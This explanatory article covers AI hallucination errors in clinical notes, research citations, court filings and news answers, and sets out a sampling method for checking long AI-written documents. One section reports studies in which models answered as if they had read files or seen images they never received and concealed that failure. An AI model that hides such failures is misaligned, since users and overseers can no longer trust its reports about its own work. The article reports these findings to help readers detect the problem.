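Doctors increasingly use AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. The conversation is the note's only source, so nearly all of the note's errors are content failures. The tools can invent a symptom, change what the patient said, or leave something out. Inventions and changes are hallucinations by the definition used here, but omissions are not.

Elham Asgari and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Clinicians compared AI-written notes from 18 versions of the system, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of the consultations. Hallucinations included inventions and statements that reversed or distorted what someone had said. Reviewers also judged whether each error was major, meaning it could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

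| | Sentences checked | With an error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, in the notes | 12,999 | 191 (1.5%) | 84 |
| Omissions, from the transcripts | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.5%) | 286 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% compared with 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they produced more than three times as many major errors. A doctor who checked only whether each sentence in the note was true would have missed every omission, because an omission leaves no sentence to check. To catch one, the reader has to remember the consultation or go back to the recording.

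The rates apply to the particular system the researchers tested, and they fell as the researchers improved the system's instructions. The researchers worked for a company that makes such a tool, so they had an interest in a good result. But they checked whole notes instead of waiting for a complaint, which avoids the main weakness of the legal record.

Auditors in Ontario also found errors by testing. AI note-taking tools intended for the province's doctors hallucinated or gave incorrect or incomplete information during a government purchasing process, according to a Canadian broadcaster's story from May 2026 reposted on home.social's *#aihallucinations* page. These errors came to light before the province had relied on the tests to choose its tools, whereas the courts and the Australian government learned of errors only after someone had submitted the work.

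### Research papers

In January 2026 GPTZero reported that it had checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found about 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1%. Several expert reviewers had approved each paper. The conference's organisers replied that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate the research.

GPTZero found these faulty references by using software to look up each citation and having people review the results. The company sells that software, so it benefits from publicity about the problem. The check covered only whether the cited works existed, so a paper could have misreported the findings of every work it cited and still passed.

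Other researchers have studied content failures for decades, mostly in papers that people wrote without AI. In a 2025 review of 46 studies, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas found that 16.9% of the citations checked in medical papers did not properly support the statement, and 8.0% had serious errors. These studies typically compared every citation in a sample with its source, whether or not it looked suspicious.

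The two sets of figures cover different subjects and authors, but the gap between them is large. If each NeurIPS paper had 40 references, the 100 invented ones would be about one in 2,000. Serious content failures in the medical papers were about one in 12. An invented reference brings publicity because it suggests careless use of AI. But misreading a source has long been an ordinary fault in scholarship, and few people look for it.

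The medical figures also provide a baseline for human error. People also misdescribe real sources, so finding that error in a paper doesn't prove that a model made it. Invented references are much stronger evidence of AI use, which is another reason they dominate lists of AI mistakes.

### Why invented sources dominate the public cases

One search can show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case carefully to show that a lawyer has misdescribed it, and the lawyer may reply that the case is open to interpretation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool that matches citations against more than 18 million on record. It can show that a case exists, but not whether the case supports the argument. A reader skimming the document may not even notice a misdescribed case, since it often comes from a related area of law,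 as Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out.

According to the legal news site Above the Law, a lawyer in 2024 had to explain why a filing attributed the phrase "make a mockery of the law" to a Supreme Court opinion. The opinion referred to an absurdity, and the AI had taken "mockery" from quotations of other cases that the opinion cited. Everyone involved could easily have missed this kind of error, because the opinion was real and the wording fitted the argument.

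Errors in how filings use real cases often become public only because they appear next to invented cases. In the English case of Al-Haroun, 18 of the 45 authorities in two witness statements did not exist. Many of the other 27 were irrelevant, misquoted or did not support the argument, according to BIICL's *AI fabricated citations and the legal profession*. *Mata v. Avianca* involved a similar mixture. Once a court finds one invented case, it has good reason to read the rest. It has no such reason when every case is real, and the Delaware errors might have gone unnoticed if the other side had not read the cases.

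Some invented cases also escape notice. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia order in which a judge sided with a party who appeared to have relied on fake citations. An appeals court later vacated the order. If a judge can miss an invented case, judges have probably also missed some misdescriptions of real ones.

The bias also affects how the falling count should be read. Suppose that opponents expose 80% of invented cases but only 10% of misdescribed ones, and that better tools remove most of the invented cases without affecting the others:

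| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases in filings | 100 | 20 |
| Misdescribed real cases in filings | 500 | 500 |
| Errors exposed | 130 | 66 |
| Errors not exposed | 470 | 454 |

The number of exposed errors halves, but the number that nobody exposes falls by only 3%. Before the change, invented cases make up most of the exposed errors, even though misdescribed cases are five times as common. These figures are hypothetical, and better models may also misread fewer cases. But Charlotin's count alone isn't enough to tell a real improvement from a shift towards errors that are harder to prove.

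Lawyers are overrepresented in the public record because opposing lawyers are paid to find their mistakes, and judges describe those mistakes in published decisions. A market report has no opposing side, and a patient may never see the doctor's note. The shortage of known cases in other professions is therefore weak evidence that their documents contain fewer errors.

### What audits of every answer find

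News organisations have carried out the largest such audit. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists assessed all the answers, including those that looked sound, and reported these results:

- 45% had at least one significant problem of any kind.
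- 31% had a serious problem with sourcing, such as a missing, misleading or incorrect attribution.
- 20% had a major problem with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The sourcing category combines several faults, so it does not separate reference failures from content failures. An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, came closer to separating them, finding that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles either differed from the original or did not appear in the article cited. These were content failures involving real articles, and journalists found them by comparing the quotations with the articles.

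In a comparable test, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. They asked the questions and judged all the answers themselves, so the result did not depend on an opponent noticing something odd.

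These audits support the idea that public cases underrepresent content failures. They are consistent with HalluHard, where web search removed most of GPT-5.2's reference failures but left many claims that real sources did not support. The audits do not show how large the bias is in court filings, because the tasks and tools differ. The news assistants, for example, could search the web, which should make them less likely to invent sources than the chatbot behind *Mata v. Avianca*. Developers have also replaced the systems tested in the news and legal audits, so the best current tools probably have lower failure rates.

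To measure the bias directly, researchers would have to read every case cited in a random sample of court filings, and no published study appears to have done this. Brinsa describes a Stanford study that aimed to detect AI-assisted writing in 127,518 civil complaints from California and Oklahoma, but that kind of detection can't show whether a complaint describes the law correctly.

### Who paid for the errors

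Courts have generally held the person who signed a document responsible for it, even if another person or an AI wrote it. The table shows the consequences in four American cases and for Deloitte.

| Case | Who was held responsible | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Two lawyers and their firm | $5,000 penalty, and letters to the client and the judges falsely named as authors |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Lead lawyer and the clients | $15,500 fine, opponents' legal fees, claims permanently dismissed |
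| *Leiske v. Kidd* | Lawyer who signed the brief | $2,500 penalty |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | The lawyers | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |
| Deloitte's Australian report | The firm | Repaid the final instalment, about 22% of the price |

NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains that the clients in *Couvrette* lost their claims partly because the court saw signs that one of them had taken part. Vaquill puts total penalties and fees at $110,204, the largest amount for lawyers in its American data. In *Leiske*, by contrast, the plaintiffs won the underlying dispute. Will treated their firm's policy and training as exceptional circumstances and did not hold the firm jointly responsible.

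Lawyers have had little success defending themselves by blaming someone else. In Al-Haroun, the client admitted producing the false research with AI tools and other online sources. His solicitor had relied on it without checking, accepted that this was a grave professional error and reported himself to the SRA. The SRA states in its notice that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for work they prepare with it. Supervisors may also be in breach if they do not adequately review a junior colleague's work.

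Lawyers who respond badly when their errors are discovered tend to receive harsher penalties. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In a case Brinsa describes, a federal prosecutor blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that they came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. These penalties were partly for what the lawyers did after the errors came to light, so they were harsher than penalties for the errors alone would have been.

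The typical fine gives lawyers little financial reason to check their citations. The median is $3,000 among the American entries for lawyers that list a sum of money. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and reading the cited cases takes five hours, checking a brief costs $1,500. The fine alone would justify that cost only if an unchecked brief had at least a 50% chance of leading to a $3,000 penalty. Suspension, a lost client or a damaged reputation may matter far more than the fine, but a lawyer faces those only if someone finds the error.

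Other people bear much of the burden in the meantime. Opponents have to look up the cases, and the SRA notes that courts have had to order more evidence and hold extra hearings. In Australia, an outside academic found the errors only after the department had published the report. When nobody finds a content failure, the author faces no consequences, and the harm falls on whoever relied on the document, such as a client who received bad advice or a patient whose next doctor trusts the note.

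## How to check a long AI-written document

Most people don't have time to check every claim in a long document, so they have to decide what to check and in what order. Suppose a language model has written a 3,000-word briefing for a city council on replacing diesel buses with electric ones, using a 90-page consultant's report and web searches. The briefing contains 120 checkable claims, cites 40 sources and recommends buying 60 buses. A council officer who spent three minutes on each claim, about the average in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, would need six hours to check them all.

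### Why a clean first page proves little

Suppose the first page contains 20 of the 120 claims, and the officer finds that all 20 are correct. This is weak evidence about the other 100, because a text usually opens with the facts the model is most likely to get right. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, the error rate roughly doubled after the first 100 words.

Suppose the briefing contains six errors. If they are equally likely to be on any page, the first page will have no errors about a third of the time. If claims on the first page are half as likely to be wrong as later ones, that page will have no errors more than half the time.

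### What a random sample can prove

A better method is to number the claims and have a random number generator choose 30. Suppose the officer checks those 30 and finds no errors. To see how many errors the briefing could still contain, imagine placing them one at a time. The first has 90 places outside the sample out of 120, the second has 89 out of the remaining 119, and so on. If the briefing contains D errors, the chance that the sample misses them all is

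(90/120) × (89/119) × (88/118) × …, with D fractions in all.

The chance that a random sample of 30 claims contains no errors is 75% if one of the 120 claims is wrong, 23% if five are, 6.8% if nine are and 4.9% if ten are. At the 95% level, the officer rules out any number of errors that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. This excludes ten or more errors, but up to 9 of the 120 claims could still be wrong. The 95% refers to how often the method would catch a document with ten or more errors, since a sample of 30 would include at least one of them at least 95% of the time.

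An ASTM standard covers this situation, in which someone inspects part of a finite batch and finds no defects. Doctors often use a quicker approximation called the "rule of three". If n cases produce no bad events, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for more than 30 cases.

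For 30 claims, the rule gives 10%, or 12 errors in the briefing. That is too high because the rule assumes an unlimited number of claims, and the officer has already checked a quarter of those in the briefing.

| Claims checked, none wrong | Errors still possible, exact | Errors still possible, rule of three | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 36 | 30 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 12 | 1.5 hours |
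| 60 | 4 | 6 | 3 hours |
| 90 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 hours |
| 120 | 0 | 3 | 6 hours |

If one of the 30 claims turned out to be wrong, the exact limit would rise from 9 errors to 16.

These limits assume that the officer recognises every error in the sample, but even experts miss some. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD students to check AI-written research reports on their own specialities. It hid claims with known answers among the others, and about four in five of these hidden claims were wrong. Without help, the students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although their full pay depended on passing this test. If the officer recognises 60% of the errors in the sample, finding none is consistent with up to 17 errors in the briefing.

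### Giving more weight to later and costlier claims

A simple random sample treats a wrong founding date the same as a wrong price per bus. To avoid this, the officer could divide the 30 checks as follows:

- Check all ten claims on which the recommendation depends, such as the price, the winter range and the subsidy deadline. Suppose they are all after the first page.
- Check 18 of the other 90 claims after the first page, chosen at random (one in five).
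- Check two of the 20 claims on the first page, chosen at random (one in ten).

To estimate the total number of errors, the officer counts each error among the ten high-stakes claims once, because the officer has checked all of those. Each error found among the other later claims counts as five, and each one found on the first page counts as ten.

This plan protects the decision but puts a looser limit on errors in the whole document. If all 30 checked claims are correct, none of the ten costly ones is wrong, but up to 16 of the other 110 could be. With a simple random sample, the limit was 9 for the whole briefing. A council deciding whether to buy buses should prefer the weighted plan, while someone comparing the accuracy of two models should use the simple random sample.

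Huang and colleagues also sampled by importance and risk, checking 40 claims per report, but they did not test whether this prevented more harm than a simple sample. The case for this method therefore rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The evidence for checking later passages more heavily mostly compares the opening with everything after it, so the last page doesn't need more checks than the middle.

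The officer should start with the claims where an error would do the most harm, then check the others in random order. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues saw that people concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse over long sessions. They give no figures, but an officer who works from the first page to the last would be most tired when checking the recommendation.

### Confirm that the model received the source document

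Before checking individual claims, the officer should find out whether the model received the consultant's report. If it didn't, there is little point in going through the draft claim by claim. Quick checks like this come first because they can reveal a problem that makes the slower ones unnecessary, though no study appears to have compared different orders of checking.

A model may not report that it could not read a file. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a question about an attached file and disabled the tools for reading it. On average, the models answered without reporting the failure 62.5% of the time, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

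Similar failures occur with images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models confidently described images nobody had supplied in more than 60% of cases. Adding instructions common in tests of such models raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from 1,116 science questions and gave the text to 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 9.2% of the responses pointed out that necessary visual evidence was missing. The other responses were not all hallucinations, because the models had been asked for an answer and the text still contained clues.

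Seeing the file's name and page count on the screen does not confirm that the program extracted its text. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) reports a test in which researchers cut off 1.8 million large PDFs at one mebibyte, as a web archive had done. One common program opened 98.9% of them, but 72.4% of the files yielded no text.

A simple way to test whether a model received a file is to ask it to quote particular lines and compare them with the original. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI services by asking them to quote the first three lines of public web files. Google's service read 34% of the files. When it failed, the model received only about 200 tokens, the length of an error message. The opening lines can't show that the rest of a file arrived, so the reader should also ask for a sentence from the last page, a footnote and a figure from a table.

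Even a text with no words missing may lack formatting that a human reader would see in the original. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, asked models to identify the requirements marked with red text or highlighting in 76 policy documents. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, combining the share of marked requirements the model found with the share of its answers that were right. The score was 0.69 when the converted text kept the formatting, 0.15 with a popular converter and 0.08 with plain text. If the consultant had marked outdated bus prices in red, the model might have treated them as current.

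Developers can prevent a model from reading only part of a file. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital's system that puts either all of a file's text into the model's context or none of it. If the file doesn't fit, the model has to work through it with other tools. The designers chose this so that the model wouldn't answer as if it had read a whole document after seeing only part of it.

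### Confirm that each cited source exists

The officer can then look up the 40 sources. The annotators for *CiteAudit* (2026) searched scholarly databases, publishers' websites and library collections for each work, then compared its title, authors, publication, year and identifier with the citation. They counted a citation as real only if these core details matched.

Software can look up citations quickly. In *CiteCheck* (2026), each lookup took 8.7 seconds on average, so 40 would take about six minutes. A person will need to check some results. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) classifies citations as existing, fabricated, or "unresolved". The unresolved citations include real papers with incomplete records and invented ones that partly match an unrelated work.

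Asking a chatbot whether its references are real is an unreliable way to check them. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with access to web search on 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than tossing a coin. The best model scored 56%, but it rejected 88% of the valid references along with all the invalid ones.

### Read the cited passage

The last check is to open the source and see whether it supports the claim. This takes the most time because the officer has to find the right passage, understand it in context and compare every part of the claim with it. Because a report may paraphrase its source, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) advises its annotators to search for several paraphrases of the key terms.

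Three minutes per claim may be too little for technical material. Experts spent more than 400 hours, including repeated rounds of review, on Huang and colleagues' test set of 944 claims, which is at least 25 minutes per claim. Some difficult claims took hours.

The officer can't skip this step, because a misreported source passes both earlier checks. If the briefing cites a real transport study for a 12% loss of range in winter, but the study's figure is 32%, the council could buy buses that can't complete their routes.

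Software can reduce the time spent searching for evidence. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims successfully 94% of the time when they saw evidence one sentence at a time, most useful first, and 74% of the time when they saw a fixed selection. They also read fewer sentences when the evidence was ranked, 2.5 on average instead of 3.9. Participants in *HANSEL* (2026) reached correct answers faster when they could inspect the evidence an AI agent had used. The timing covered only trials they answered correctly, so it doesn't show whether the tool helped when they were misled.

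The results in *PageGuide* (2026) were less encouraging. Highlighting evidence on web pages cut the average verification time from 73 to 67 seconds, but barely changed how long people took to check wrong answers. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) suggests that readers may sometimes have relied on explanations of why a passage was risky instead of inspecting the source themselves, though it does not establish this.

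The officer should reach a verdict before reading an AI checker's. Huang and colleagues had experts do this, then showed them the checker's conclusions and reasons. The experts' accuracy rose from 60.8% to about 80% in the first round, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger checkers. In the first round, when an expert had been right and the checker was wrong, the expert kept the right answer about five times in six. When both had been wrong, none of the experts found the right answer.

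This is a better result than Shi and colleagues found when they gave people AI help. Huang's participants were specialists, had already examined each claim and knew the checker could be wrong. They also returned to the same claims several times, which might have improved their accuracy even without the checker.

### Changing how the model writes the document

**Asking for a shorter document leaves fewer claims to check.** If the briefing were 1,000 words and contained 40 claims, the officer could check all of them in two hours. Accuracy is a weaker reason to ask for a shorter document. Zhao and colleagues' shorter biographies were somewhat more accurate, but nobody has repeated the test at 3,000 words.

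**The model can write one section at a time from its own sources.** Summarising in chunks reduced the fall in accuracy at the end of Llama's summaries. A small medical trial also supports working in parts. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a model answered a fixed set of questions about each patient with heart failure and linked key details to the records. Doctors using the summaries often reviewed records faster without losing accuracy. For the briefing, the model could write the section on batteries from the battery studies alone. The officer would then have to check that the sections agreed, because the model would not have seen them together.

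**Starting a fresh session after an error is worth trying.** Sinha and colleagues' results support this for models that don't think before answering, but nobody appears to have run a trial of it on documents. The officer loses little by starting over if they supply the original sources again and leave out the faulty draft.

**Requiring an exact quotation** for each important claim lets the officer search the source for it and read the surrounding text. This should save time, although the quotation may be invented or taken out of context. The requirement can also backfire, since Naboulsi found that asking for citations increased fabrication in post-trained models. Guo and colleagues found a related problem with fixed answer formats, such as multiple choice. When they removed the format requirement, the share of failures that three models left unreported fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. A template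 for quotations should therefore allow "no supporting passage found" as an answer.

**Giving the model permission to abstain can help.** Guo and colleagues told the same three models not to guess and to report any problems. This cut the rate of concealed failures from 64–83% to 25–50%. That is a large improvement, but concealed failures are still too common for the officer to skip checking that the file arrived. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), suitable prompts made models decline more unsolvable mathematics problems while rarely declining solvable ones. But in *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), adding negative examples to the prompt made a small Qwen model also decline questions it should have answered.

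Some systems combine both measures. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes one that has to cite the tax documents it retrieves and declines to answer when the evidence is too weak. The system abstained most often when the retrieved documents matched the question poorly.

**Letting the model reason for longer can help.** *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that longer reasoning made references easier to verify, but the results varied widely between the papers used as prompts. In roughly the worst tenth of papers, the researchers could verify 43% of references at low effort and 53% at high effort. In the best group, they could verify 97% at low effort and 100% at high effort. The officer would still need to look up every source.

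### When a 1% error rate produces mostly false alarms

Some claims deserve a check because the events they describe are rare. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Adam Kucharski imagines using AI agents to search each day's news for an event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having happened. He assumes the agents are wrong 1% of the time, whether by missing a real event or by reporting one that didn't happen. Under these assumptions, when the agents report the event, there is only about a 9% chance that it happened.

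There are two ways this could occur:

- The event happened and the agents found it: 0.1% × 99% = 0.099%.
- The event did not happen and the agents made it up: 99.9% × 1% = 0.999%.

A false report is about ten times as likely as a true one, so ten out of eleven reports are false alarms. The probability that the event happened is

0.099 / (0.099 + 0.999) = 9%.

If the event happened on one day in ten, the same agents' reports would be right about 92% of the time, only because the event is more common. Kucharski took his 1% false-alarm rate from a test of short summaries, and the rate in a search for rare events could be higher or lower.

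If the bus briefing says that a battery fire closed two depots last week, the officer should look for the original report before checking an ordinary statement about ticket prices. A second check with the same 1% error rate would raise the probability that the claim is true from 9% to about 91%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first. Asking the same model again would not be an independent check, because some errors recur every time.

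### When checking costs more than writing

Suppose the officer could write the bus briefing unaided in eight hours. With the model, prompting and editing take an hour, and confirming that the file arrived and the sources exist takes another. That leaves six hours to save before the model becomes the slower option:

(480 − 60 − 60) / 120 = 3 minutes per claim.

If each claim takes more than three minutes to check, checking every claim takes longer than writing the briefing unaided. At 25 minutes per claim, checking them all would take 50 hours. Checking only 30 claims at three minutes each would bring the total to 3.5 hours, but up to 9 errors could remain. A briefing written unaided would probably contain some errors too.

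Surveys suggest that many workers are near the break-even point. Slashdot's *AI's Productivity Boost?* summarises a 2026 survey of 1,000 desk workers and 400 executives in the US and UK:

| | Time AI saves per week | Time spent reviewing its work | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 4 hours 36 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes | 16 minutes gained |
| Other users | 3 hours 36 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes | 14 minutes lost |

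Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a net loss of 10 minutes a week for American respondents and a gain of two minutes for British ones. Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* reports a smaller offset, with rework taking up 37% of the time saved. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), 77% of employees said AI-generated work took longer to review than human work. These figures are all workers' own estimates, and Workday sells business software, so they are less reliable than timing people at work.

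In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 scientists spent about 46.5 hours logged in to a tool while writing and curating a climate report with AI. The number of references rose from 26 in the AI draft to 67 in the final version, so much of the work went beyond correcting what the model had written.

Checking can be much faster when the reviewer already knows the facts. In *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system*, clinicians took a median of 2 minutes to review an AI-written record, compared with 17 minutes to write one. That study covered 24 documents about one patient, and a separate program had already checked the drafts against fixed rules.

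Omissions take a long time to find because the reviewer has to read the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4 took 16 seconds to summarise a simulated patient record, while clinicians took about seven minutes just to read one. To be sure nothing important was missing, a doctor would still need most of those seven minutes. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a well-written AI discharge summary that listed a patient's drugs but not the reasons for an unusual combination, which the next doctor still needed to know.

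The bus briefing could have the same fault. If the consultant's report warns that the depot's electricity supply can't charge 60 buses and the briefing leaves this out, checking all 120 claims won't reveal the omission. The officer would have to read the 90 pages, and reading them and taking notes is already much of the work of writing the briefing.
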